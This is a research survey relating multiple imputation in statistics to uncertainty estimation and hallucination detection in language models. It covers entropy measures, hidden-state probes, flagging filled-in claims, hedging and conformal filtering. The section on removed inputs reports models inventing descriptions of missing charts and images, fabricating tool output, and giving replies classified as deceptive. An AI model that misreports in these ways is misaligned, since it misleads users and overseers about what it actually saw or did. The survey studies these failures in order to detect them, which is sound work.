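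These correlations compare responses about different people. They probably arise partly because some people are better documented than others, which affects all the drafts about a person in the same way. A user with ten drafts about one person needs to know which is best, and Bouchard and colleagues did not test this. Even a good choice leaves the user with only one of the ten draws.

### Spread can mean many good answers

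In the weighing study, each lost reading had one true value, so any spread between draws for it reflected what the researcher didn't know. But a model asked to name a yellow fruit can correctly answer "banana" or "lemon". Ten draws split equally between those answers have an entropy of 0.69, the same as ten guesses split equally between two possible birthdays, only one of which can be right.

Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, separate the two cases by putting earlier answers back into the prompt. If the model has good information, adding "lemon" to the prompt as one answer shouldn't make "banana" much less likely. If it is guessing, it may copy whatever answer is in the prompt.

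They first repeated one answer up to 100 times. The model began almost certain that London is the capital of the UK, and 100 repetitions of "Paris" lowered London's probability only to about 96%. (They counted only these two answers, so the two probabilities add up to 1.) For the national instrument of Ireland, the model initially gave the harp 94% and the uilleann pipes 6%. When they repeated the wrong answer, the harp's probability quickly fell almost to zero. When a question had several right answers, as with "Name a city in the UK", repeating one of them left the others fairly likely.

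To turn this into a score, they draw one answer, add it to the prompt and draw a second. They then measure how strongly the second depends on the first by the mutual information,

I = Σ q(a, b) ln [q(a, b) / (q₁(a) q₂(b))]

where q(a, b) is the probability of drawing a and then b, and q₁ and q₂ are the overall probabilities of the first and second answers. If the second fruit doesn't depend on the first, I = 0. If the model chooses equally between two birthdays and its second answer repeats the first 90% of the time, I = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37. The entropy of a single answer is 0.69 in both cases.

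As in the coin example, we can tell the two cases apart only from sequences of draws. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues assume that correct answers to a question are independent of one another. The divergence between the model's distribution over pairs of answers and any independent distribution equals the mutual information, I, plus a term that can't be negative, so I is a lower bound on how far the model is from the truth. A high value shows that something is wrong, but a model that gives the same false birthday every time has a mutual information of zero, so a low value doesn't show that the model is right.

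They tested the method with Gemini 1.0 Pro. It performed about as well as semantic entropy on TriviaQA and AmbigQA, two sets of mostly single-answer questions. They then mixed each set with an equal number of questions such as "Name a type of" some object, chosen because the model's answers varied. On the high-entropy questions, a threshold on semantic entropy made the system abstain almost every time. A threshold on mutual information let it answer many more of them with few mistakes.

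The mixed test favoured the method, because the model's answers to the added questions were almost always right, so a system that answered all of them would have done just as well. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports much worse results for mutual information on newer models. With Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA, mutual information scored 0.014 and semantic entropy 0.421, where 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 is perfect. The earlier study had found the two about equal on AmbigQA, so how well the method works may depend heavily on the model. A model might also take the first answer as a hint to give a different one. Its second fruit would then depend on the first, and the mutual information would be high even though both answers were right.

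Other methods have trouble with multiple answers too. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that existing uncertainty measures performed close to chance on ambiguous questions. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, Tomov and colleagues also proved that agreement between answers, or between models, is guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only if the question is unambiguous. *MAQA* (2024) found that measures lost more accuracy on questions with several true answers than on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, most of which still call for a single answer.

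Staliūnaitė and colleagues' own fix is a separate classifier that estimates whether a question is ambiguous. One of their examples is the question of how many levels there are in Pac-Man, where the answer could be 256 in total or the 21 before the difficulty stops rising. Using semantic entropy alone, their system estimated a 74% chance that the model's answer was wrong. Adding the ambiguity estimate reduced this to nearly zero. It also raised semantic entropy's score from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA.

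Some of this gain may be unrelated to ambiguity. On TriviaQA, giving the same system the dataset's ambiguity labels instead of its own estimates raised the score only to 0.673. The classifier also needs labelled training examples, and it rated the Pac-Man question (0.53) only slightly more likely to be ambiguous than one about the number of lines in a sonnet (0.44).

Neither repair extends easily to whole texts. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues note that their independence assumption fails when each answer is partial, such as one part of a story, because each part should depend on what came before. When the user can say which meaning they intend, making the question more specific is simpler. Asking how many Pac-Man levels there are in total leaves one correct value, so disagreement between draws is again evidence of ignorance.

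### Claims in one draft depend on each other

Suppose a model writes five biographies of the same person. Three say the person was born in Leeds in 1931 and went to Leeds University. The other two say the person was born in York in 1934 and went to Durham. Each majority claim has a frequency of 0.6. If the claims were independent, all three would appear together in about 0.22 of the biographies (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), but they appear together in 0.6.

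Now suppose the five drafts are:

| Draft | Birthplace | Birth year | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds | 1931 | Durham |
| 2 | Leeds | 1931 | Durham |
| 3 | Leeds | 1934 | Leeds |
| 4 | York | 1931 | Leeds |
| 5 | York | 1934 | Leeds |

Leeds, 1931 and Leeds University each still have a frequency of 0.6, so voting on each claim separately gives the same biography as before, but this time no draft contains that biography. A system that only counts how often each claim appears cannot distinguish the two sets of drafts.

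This does little harm if the facts are unrelated, since the most common value for each may still be the best guess. It matters when facts constrain one another. If the drafts confuse two people with the same name, a biography assembled by voting might describe neither. If one draft's birth year ends up beside another's graduation year, the person could appear to have finished university at 15.

Multiple imputation handles dependence by drawing the missing values in a record together, so that each completed record is plausible as a whole, and by pooling only the results. When the user has a particular question, the same method works for texts, with the question answered from each draft before the answers are pooled. Suppose the question is whether the person went to university in the city of their birth. In the first set of drafts, the answer is yes in three of the five, a frequency of 0.6.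 In the second set, it is yes only in draft 3, a frequency of 0.2. Multiplying the separate frequencies of Leeds as birthplace and Leeds as university would give 0.36 for both sets. Someone who wants a whole biography has no single question whose answers can be pooled, so choosing one draft is the easiest way to keep the facts consistent.

Dependence between claims also makes the evidence for a draft look stronger than it is. A model writes each sentence to fit the ones before it, so if it guesses Leeds first, the university may follow from that guess. Two matching claims then provide little more evidence than one. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a whole life to match. Several sampled biographies were very similar despite being based on false information. When the researchers asked about the profession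 in a separate conversation, the model's answers disagreed.

They address this by asking about each claim without the rest of the text. A model writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each question three times in a new session. It then estimates how much the answers contradict that claim and earlier claims. On biographies, the average contradiction was 7% for GPT-4o but 32% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Farquhar and colleagues kept the earlier text in the prompt, which makes questions clearer but lets an early error influence the answers.

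Fan and colleagues combine the contradiction score with the number of drafts that support the claim. They also carry part of the penalty for a contradicted claim over to the claims after it. On biographies of 50 people, the average AUROC across six models was 0.864, compared with 0.833 for counting support alone. Most of the gain came from the separate questions. On the four models for which they tested it, carrying the penalty forward raised the average only from 0.849 to 0.856, a small difference for 50 people, especially since errors about the same person tend to occur together. The gain from the questions is compatible with Bouchard and colleagues' finding that questions do badly on their own, because Fan and colleagues use them to adjust the counts.

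### When one model writes and another judges

Rubin's rules also require the person who fills the gaps and the person who analyses the data to make compatible assumptions, which Xiao-Li Meng called congeniality in 1994. *Robust variance estimation for multiple imputation using predictive mean matching* (Yu, D'Agostino McGowan and Williamson, 2026) describes congeniality roughly as meaning that a single Bayesian model could contain both the imputation and the analysis. When the assumptions are not congenial, Rubin's rules can give a variance that is too small or too large.

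The weighing study shows how the variance can be too large. Suppose the person filling the gaps knows from a census that the population mean is exactly 70 kg, and draws the 40 lost weights around it. The analyst doesn't know about the census and applies Rubin's rules. The reported standard error is 1.18 kg, the same value that was too small when the researcher drew around the mean of the 60 readings. Here it is too large, because with many draws the pooled estimate is 0.6 times the mean of the 60 readings plus 0.4 × 70, and only the first part varies from study to study. The true standard error is therefore 0.6 × 1.29 = 0.77 kg, and the 95% interval contains the true mean more than 99% of the time.

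An imputation model that leaves out something the analyst cares about can cause the opposite error. Yu and colleagues give the example of an imputation model that omits an interaction included in the analysis, such as height affecting weight differently in men and women. Simpler omissions can also bias the estimate. If men weigh 10 kg more than women on average and the imputer ignores sex, the filled-in weights don't differ by sex on average. With 40% of each group's weights missing, the estimated difference shrinks to about 6 kg. Yu and colleagues note that a better variance formula doesn't remove this kind of bias. In their simulations, intervals from Rubin's rules had coverage up to about 23 percentage points below 95% in some settings and above 95% in others.

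With language models, the model that writes the answers corresponds to the imputer, and the software that groups or grades them corresponds to the analyst. Nobody has a joint statistical model of the two, so Meng's condition applies only by analogy, but a mismatch can likewise make the measured uncertainty too high or too low. If five draws are "1998" and five are "1 October 1998", as in the BSkyB example, the entropy is 0.69 when the software separates them and zero when it groups them. Zero is right for a user who only needs the year, but if the user needs the day, half the draws don't give it.

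Looser matching can make the entropy depend on the order in which answers are compared. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if either one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", although those two contradict each other. If software compares each answer only with the first member of a group, starting with "1998" puts all three in one group, with an entropy of zero. Starting with the two full dates gives two groups and an entropy of 0.64.

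The best fix is to compare answers at the level of detail the user's question requires. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), one uncertainty measure detected errors slightly better when it used the question as well as the answers (average AUROC of 0.759 versus 0.742).

The choice of judge can also change which answers count as errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues graded the same Qwen3 answers to AmbigQA in two ways. A small language model accepted 53% of them, while a stricter automatic measure of factual agreement gave an average score of 0.33. For example, the language model accepted "2001" where the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year", but the stricter measure did not. A detector that flags "2001" as an error would therefore be right only under the stricter measure.

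Researchers disagree about whether the judge should be a different model. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose a judge from another model family to avoid bias towards answers from similar models. Fan and colleagues had the same model write the questions and answer them, also to avoid bias. These choices suit different purposes. Questioning the same model makes sense when checking whether its claims match its other output, since information from another model would confuse the result. Checking whether the claims are true requires a judge with information that the first model may lack.

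## Can the filled-in parts of an answer be identified?

A statistician who imputes a dataset starts with a record of which cells are empty, usually a second table with a 1 for each observed value and a 0 for each missing one. A language model's answer has no such record. Researchers have tried to build one by examining the model's internal state and by tracing claims to documents. They have also removed part of the input themselves, so that they know what is missing.

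### Signals inside the model

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the probability that they could answer a question, without reference to any particular answer. They called it P(IK), for "I know". P(IK) is closer to a record of which cells were empty than P(True) is, because P(True) is the model's estimate that an answer it has already proposed is correct. P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant source material, but it generalized only partly to new tasks and was poorly calibrated on them.

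Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from a language model's hidden state whether its answers to a question would disagree. The hidden state is the long list of numbers the model computes for each word at each layer. For every training question, they recorded the hidden state from one answer and sampled ten more answers. They labelled the question "high" or "low" according to the semantic entropy of the ten, which measures how much their meanings vary, so nobody had to mark any answer right or wrong. Once trained to predict this label, the probe needs only one answer, and it worked almost as well on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

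The probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. These have low entropy because few answers are possible, so a probe could score well just by recognising them. In a stricter test, Llama 2 7B was given a helpful passage along with trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained without passages.

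Kossen and colleagues also used the probes to find wrong answers. On the training datasets, the probes did about as well as probes trained on right-or-wrong labels. On a dataset left out of training, their AUROC averaged 0.02 to 0.10 higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on correctness may learn which topics are hard in its training data, while disagreement is a property of the model itself. Sampling ten answers still detected errors better than the probes.

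The training labels also limit what these probes can find. If a model always gives the same false birthday, the entropy of its answers is zero and the label is "low", just as it is when the model correctly names the capital of France. A perfect probe would reproduce that label, so it would miss the error, as sampling does. Probes trained on correctness can catch some of these repeated errors, as Tan and colleagues' tests on consistent errors showed, but they transfer less well to new questions.

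### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the part of a model that indicates whether it has information about a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a few active features out of many thousands. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

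Some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Changing these features changed the model's behaviour:

- Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question about unknown names. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous player.
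- Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Without the change, it had declined to answer.

Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the mechanism. When a name is familiar, some of the model's components copy facts about it to the place where the answer will appear. The unknown-name feature suppresses this copying. The effects on refusal were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

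These features indicate whether a model recognises a name, not whether it has a particular fact. A model can recognise a minor politician's name without having any information about the person's birthday, and a record of empty cells would need to mark that birthday as missing.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, show how a familiar name can lead a model to a wrong answer. Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago in training text, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago instead of Honolulu. To find such cases among 12,293 questions, they blocked the model from using the name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

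In Llama 3 8B, existing detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but reached only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. Training the model to refuse worked on 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the name, not whether the answer is true. Chicago resembles a value imputed by regression, because the model predicts it from related information.

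Associated errors were most common for well-known subjects. They made up about 29% of the wrong answers about the most popular subjects, compared with about 1% for the least popular. Of all answers about the most popular subjects, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Internal signals should therefore work best for obscure people, who are also the people models fabricate most about.

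*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) finds that a linear classifier can separate true from hallucinated answers in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *HalluSAE* (2026), which detects hallucinations with sparse autoencoders, scored 0.93 on familiar data and 0.80 on new data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) warns that reported progress in detection depends heavily on how researchers build their benchmarks.

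Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states improve error detection when added to other evidence. Their baseline detector combined the prompt, the answer's text, its word probabilities and the agreement between samples. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 when models had to recall catalogue numbers for software weaknesses and attack techniques, and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The gain on the recall task was smaller partly because the baseline left little room for improvement, since for one model the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98.

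### Tracing claims to a document

When the prompt includes documents, a system can check each claim against them. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this with the hidden states of a separate observer model, so it also works on answers from commercial models whose internal states are unavailable. On a dataset of answers labelled for unsupported content, its best probe had an AUROC of 0.92, or 0.90 when averaged over the types of task. The training and test answers were labelled by the same rules, so the probe may have learned those rules rather than what it means for a document to support a claim.

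A claim can be unsupported by the source document without being fabricated. Suppose a report on a small company gives its address in Leeds, and a model's summary adds that the company is in England and has 200 employees. The first claim draws on good information about where Leeds is, but the model made up the number of employees. A strict check marks both as unsupported because the report states neither. Support also doesn't prove that the model used the document, since it could have guessed the same value, or that the claim is true, since the document may be wrong.

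A claim's absence from a source shows that it was invented only if the source is complete. Li and colleagues could treat any number missing from the official catalogues as invented, because the catalogues list every valid one. Their check still misses a real number attached to the wrong weakness. Most facts have no complete list, so a checker must be able to report that it found no evidence. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one model lists the claims in an answer, then searches the web and marks each as true, false or unsure. This measures whether claims are true rather than where they came from, so it doesn't detect guesses that happen to be correct.

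A claim can also trace back to a value that was itself imputed. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) studies a system that substitutes values for missing scans and tests, then has a language model write reports explaining its predictions. Some reports included the claim that getting a missing brain scan was unlikely to matter because the scan contributed little to the prediction, but that contribution came from the substitute value. In one set-up, such claims appeared in 7.8% of sampled reports by open models and 5.4% of those by proprietary ones.

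### Removing the input

Researchers can know what is missing by removing it themselves. OpenAI did this with CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, by deleting all the charts. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded answers that acknowledged the problem, so the test resembled its training.

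The result did not hold for later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2, shows that GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on a measure that counts any attempt at an answer as a failure. The GPT-5 figure instead counts replies classified as deceptive, so it is not directly comparable with the later figures.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for two other tests. One used prompts that lacked an attachment or other content. The other used prompts that required tools the model did not have, and earlier Claude models often invented the tools' output.

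| What is missing | What counts as a failure | Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | Deceptive reply | o3 | 87% |
| Charts | Deceptive reply | GPT-5 | 9% |
| Charts, flexible reply format | Any attempt to answer | GPT-5.1 | 34% |
| Charts, flexible reply format | Any attempt to answer | GPT-5.2 | 54% |
| Charts, strict reply format | Any attempt to answer | GPT-5.1 | 34% |
| Charts, strict reply format | Any attempt to answer | GPT-5.2 | 89% |
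| Tools | Hallucination | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% |
| Tools | Hallucination | Claude Mythos Preview | 15% |
| Attachments or other content | Hallucination | Claude Mythos Preview | 6% |

A strict format, such as an instruction to output only an integer, prevents a model from abstaining. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found the same problem in models whose memory held an outdated value. The leading models never gave a wrong answer in free text, but they gave the outdated value 72% to 100% of the time when they had to enter a number.

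Noticing missing input is also different from noticing missing knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 invents inputs less often than previous models. But on factual questions it had to answer from memory, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

Outside researchers have found that models often fail to point out that an image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) removed the images from 1,116 science questions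 and tested 28 models, which pointed out the missing image and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of cases.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several kinds of medical image, 200 times each, again without supplying an image. Most of the diagnoses were of diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma. They varied enough that asking more than once would have revealed that the image was missing.

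A correct answer does not show that a model used an image. On six benchmarks, models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images, though some of that came from lucky guesses. On one set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share it kept to 57%.

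A model may ignore an image it has been given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) treated an answer as ungrounded if the model gave nearly the same response without the image. Given two matched responses, one grounded and one ungrounded, their best probes identified the ungrounded one 77% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. A user normally has only one response to judge, and on single responses a standard linear probe was 61% to 72% accurate.

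Checking whether the thing a question asks about is present may work better. In VistaQA, a set of questions about images, 27% of the questions ask about something that isn't in the image. In *Grounding the Ungroundable*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) had a second model check for this without seeing the first model's answer. Their system scored 54.7 overall, compared with 45.5 for the best published system, mostly because it did better on questions about absent things.

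Models can also make the opposite mistake. In the dementia study, reports wrongly described data as missing 3.0% of the time when no data was missing, compared with 0.19% of the time when some was. The error disappeared when the report template had a field for missing data that the model could fill with "none".

### Is there a line between recall and filling in?

Training text affects a model by degrees, whereas a dataset either contains a value or does not. If a birthday appears once in the text, training may raise the probability of the right date only to 0.6, which leaves the date neither fully stored nor missing. The model produces a well-known date and an invented one in the same way, by choosing words from a probability distribution. Cheang and colleagues' associated errors support the view that there is no sharp line between known and invented answers, because the model relies on the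 name in much the same way when it makes these errors as when it is right.

However, different computations can end in the same step. A program uses the same command to print a number it looked up and a number it drew at random. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that suppresses recall for unfamiliar names, and Cheang and colleagues found that unassociated errors were easy to detect. Both results suggest that at least some fabrication differs internally from recall.

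Both studies also made the line look sharper than it is. Ferrando and colleagues discarded names about which the model got only one fact right. Cheang and colleagues divided wrong answers at the average for correct ones, but some correct answers must fall below that average and would also count as unassociated. The evidence fits a scale with clear cases at each end better than two separate processes. A rebuilt record would therefore need a probability for each claim instead of a 1 or a 0. A record based on internal signals could still give Chicago a high probability as Obama's birthplace.

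## How should an answer show what was filled in?

Detecting a filled-in claim helps the reader only if the answer marks it. Statistical agencies mark imputed values with flags, which are extra columns showing which values in a dataset they imputed. The *Statistical Standards* of the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) require every data file to identify all its imputed values. The flag should name the imputation method and must never be blank, so that readers can't mistake an unmarked value for an observed one. For published estimates, the agency must also document how much of the data it imputed. A separate NCES rule requires the documentation to explain how to remove the imputed values.

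Statistics Canada's *Imputation* guidelines also recommend keeping the original entry beside the imputed one and recording which donor supplied the value. The Census Bureau's *2022 SIPP* (2023) describes flags that distinguish several types of imputation in a large household survey. One type is logical imputation, where the value follows from the rest of the record. A model does something similar when it infers "England" from an address in Leeds, and a flag could distinguish that inference from a guess.

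A flag needs to identify the specific value that was filled in. In CDC's *1993–1996 National Health Interview Survey Family Resources Public Use Imputed Data File*, some flags covered a whole group of related questions and showed only that at least one answer was imputed. The agency later released additional flags. A model that ends a biography with "some details may be inaccurate" likewise doesn't show the reader which details it filled in.

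NCES also warns that imputation may not be appropriate when someone examines the data for one particular school or library. The same concern applies when someone asks a model about one person, which is a reason to leave the gap empty.

### One answer in six forms

Suppose a user gives a model an architecture firm's web page and asks for a short biography of its chief architect, an invented person called Jane Marsh. The page gives her job and nothing else about her. Software samples ten drafts from the model. All ten give her job correctly and add that she studied in Sheffield. Six say she was born in Leeds in 1961, three say York in 1964, and one says Hull in 1958. The table shows six ways to present these drafts.

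| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Abstention | Jane Marsh is the firm's chief architect. I don't know where or when she was born, or where she studied. |
| Flag on each filled claim | Jane Marsh is the firm's chief architect. She was born in Leeds† in 1961† and studied in Sheffield†. († Filled in by the model, not from the web page.) |
| Complete alternatives | (1) Jane Marsh, the firm's chief architect, was born in Leeds in 1961 and studied in Sheffield. (2) Jane Marsh, the firm's chief architect, was born in York in 1964 and studied in Sheffield. (3) Jane Marsh, the firm's chief architect, was born in Hull in 1958 and studied in Sheffield. |
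| Stated probabilities | Jane Marsh is the firm's chief architect (100%). She was born in Leeds (60%) in 1961 (60%) and studied in Sheffield (100%). |
| Less specific statement | Jane Marsh is the firm's chief architect. She was born in Yorkshire in the 1960s and studied in Sheffield. |
| Summary of the draws | Jane Marsh is the firm's chief architect and studied in Sheffield. She was most likely born in Leeds in 1961, but possibly in York in 1964 or, less likely, in Hull in 1958. |

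The abstention and the flags here come from checking the drafts against the web page. The other four forms come only from comparing the drafts with one another. That comparison misses Sheffield because every draft repeats it.

| Form | Which parts were filled | How wide the spread is | Which claims go together | Where claims came from | What the reader must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Shown as gaps | Lost | Lost | Clear for what remains | Look up the missing facts |
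| Flag | Shown | Lost | Lost | Shown | Check the flagged claims or ignore them |
| Alternatives | Shown where versions differ | Range shown, frequencies lost | Shown | Lost | Compare the versions |
| Probabilities | Shown where below 100% | Shown for each claim | Lost | Lost | Decide how likely is likely enough |
| Less specific | Lost | Roughly shown | Lost | Lost | Nothing, unless the detail matters |
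| Summary | Shown where drafts differ | Roughly shown | Shown | Lost | Read a longer answer and weigh the options |

Adding flags to the summary would preserve all four kinds of information, at the cost of a longer answer.

The separate percentages don't show that Leeds always comes with 1961. They also omit any answers missing from the ten drafts, which have a combined probability of about 10% by Turing's method. Even with that correction, the percentages would describe only what the model is likely to write next, and her real birthplace may be none of the three.

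### Do models' hedges match their draws?

Words such as "probably" can replace percentages if the model chooses them to match its draws. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested this with the score

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in a response

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to the claim from its wording alone, as estimated by a language model. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that do not contradict the claim. The flat statement that Marsh was born in Leeds has a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.6, so it scores 0.6. If readers take "probably" to mean 70%, adding that word raises the score to 0.9.

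Yona and colleagues averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. On this average, a model that never hedges scores 0.5. Five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but most scores stayed below 0.6. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and failed to hedge some that varied from draw to draw.

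The scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54 when the models were asked to give a less specific answer if unsure. This is weak evidence against less specific answers. A model that says "Yorkshire" instead of "Leeds" will repeat the same answer more often, but an average that weights every level of confidence equally doesn't reflect that.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. In a check on 300 answers with added hedges, the paper's estimates of decisiveness correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 method. The 2024 scores are therefore rough, but the later ones support the same conclusion.

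Hedges may not match the draws even when confidence matches accuracy. One prompting method designed for accuracy reduced GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on a set of trivia questions from 0.57 to 0.21. Telling models to reflect on their own confidence worked better and improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

Training seems to work better than prompting. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to state a confidence score for each sentence. The training rewarded scores that closely matched how much the sentence agreed with other samples, and gave extra weight to responses where the model also correctly judged how close that match was. Another model then rewrote the scores as hedges.

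On a revised version of the faithfulness measure, the two trained models scored 0.82 and 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with the instructions to reflect. The training used only 2,000 trivia questions, but both trained models also did well on maths problems with longer answers (0.82 and 0.87). The extra weight for self-judgement mattered more for one of them, Qwen3 8B, whose stated scores reached 0.83 with it but only 0.51 without it.

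A faithful hedge shows only how much the drafts vary, so a flat statement that Marsh studied in Sheffield gets a perfect score if every draft agrees, as they do here. The two trained models were also right less often (41% and 57%) than GPT-5 (69%), so a user who wants one correct answer might be better off with GPT-5.

Other methods build hedges directly from repeated answers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a table to match levels of agreement among the answers to hedging phrases, then fine-tunes a model on the hedged answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adds hedges after the model has answered. Semantic uncertainty was the most reliable signal it tested for choosing the hedges, but measuring it requires repeated sampling, which takes a lot of compute.

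### Can a model describe its own alternatives?

A model could avoid that extra computation by listing its possible answers in one response. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) introduced SelfReflect, a measure of how well such a summary describes the answers a model would give. A judge model is given a newly sampled answer with one word hidden. It predicts the word once using the summary and once using 50 sampled answers. The closer the two predictions are, the better the summary. If a summary of the Marsh drafts left out York, for example, the judge would be worse at predicting "York".

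The tests covered 20 models and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. For nearly all the models, a summary of 20 sampled answers described the spread of possible answers better than a single answer did. Asking for a summary without sampling first usually did no better than a single answer, even when the model reasoned about the possibilities. For Qwen2.5 72B, the average error (multiplied by 1,000) was 91 for a single answer, 96 for a summary after reasoning and 84 for a summary of 20 sampled answers.

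The summaries without sampling often showed doubt in the wrong places. On 36% of questions, Qwen's reasoned summary offered several answers although its draws all agreed, and on 46% it gave a single answer although its draws disagreed. Alternatives shown to a reader should therefore come from draws, because a model asked to list alternatives may invent those too.

A judge model found the true answer in 76.0% of the summaries based on draws and 71.3% of the single answers. Part of that gain comes from naming more candidates, and the reader still has to choose between them. Summaries of ten draws were about two thirds longer than single answers and took more than twice as long to generate.

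Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write three different answers in one response. They compared it with sampling three answers from a model trained to give one. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be correct, the new model averaged 0.79 correct diagnoses per set, up from 0.62, and generated 43% less text. However, accuracy fell from 50% to 42% when they counted only one answer per question.

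Another version of their model gave a confidence for each of its three answers. On trivia questions with supporting paragraphs removed, the three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. A prompt in *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) requires "None of the above" as one of the options, so the model can give a probability that the other options are all wrong.

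### Deleting or weakening doubtful claims

Instead of showing the spread, a system can remove the claims that vary too much. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, chooses the cut-off using answers with known errors. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) and *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describe the method, which has four steps:

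1. Split each checked answer into claims and score each claim, for example by the share of other drafts that support it.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.
3. Put the n cut-offs in ascending order and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the user will accept.
4. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores below this cut-off.

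With 99 checked answers and an accepted error rate of 10%, the method uses the 90th lowest cut-off. At least 90% of new answers will then contain no false claims. If the cut-off is 0.7, the method removes Leeds and 1961 from Marsh's biography, since they score 0.6, and keeps her job and Sheffield, which score 1. The invented detail remains, but this is consistent with the guarantee, which allows errors in up to one answer in ten.

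The guarantee assumes that the checked questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) also stresses that the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose 80% of questions concern famous people and 20% obscure ones. If 98% of answers about famous people and 58% of answers about obscure people are free of errors, the average is 90%. Someone who asks only about obscure people gets far less protection than the guarantee seems to offer.

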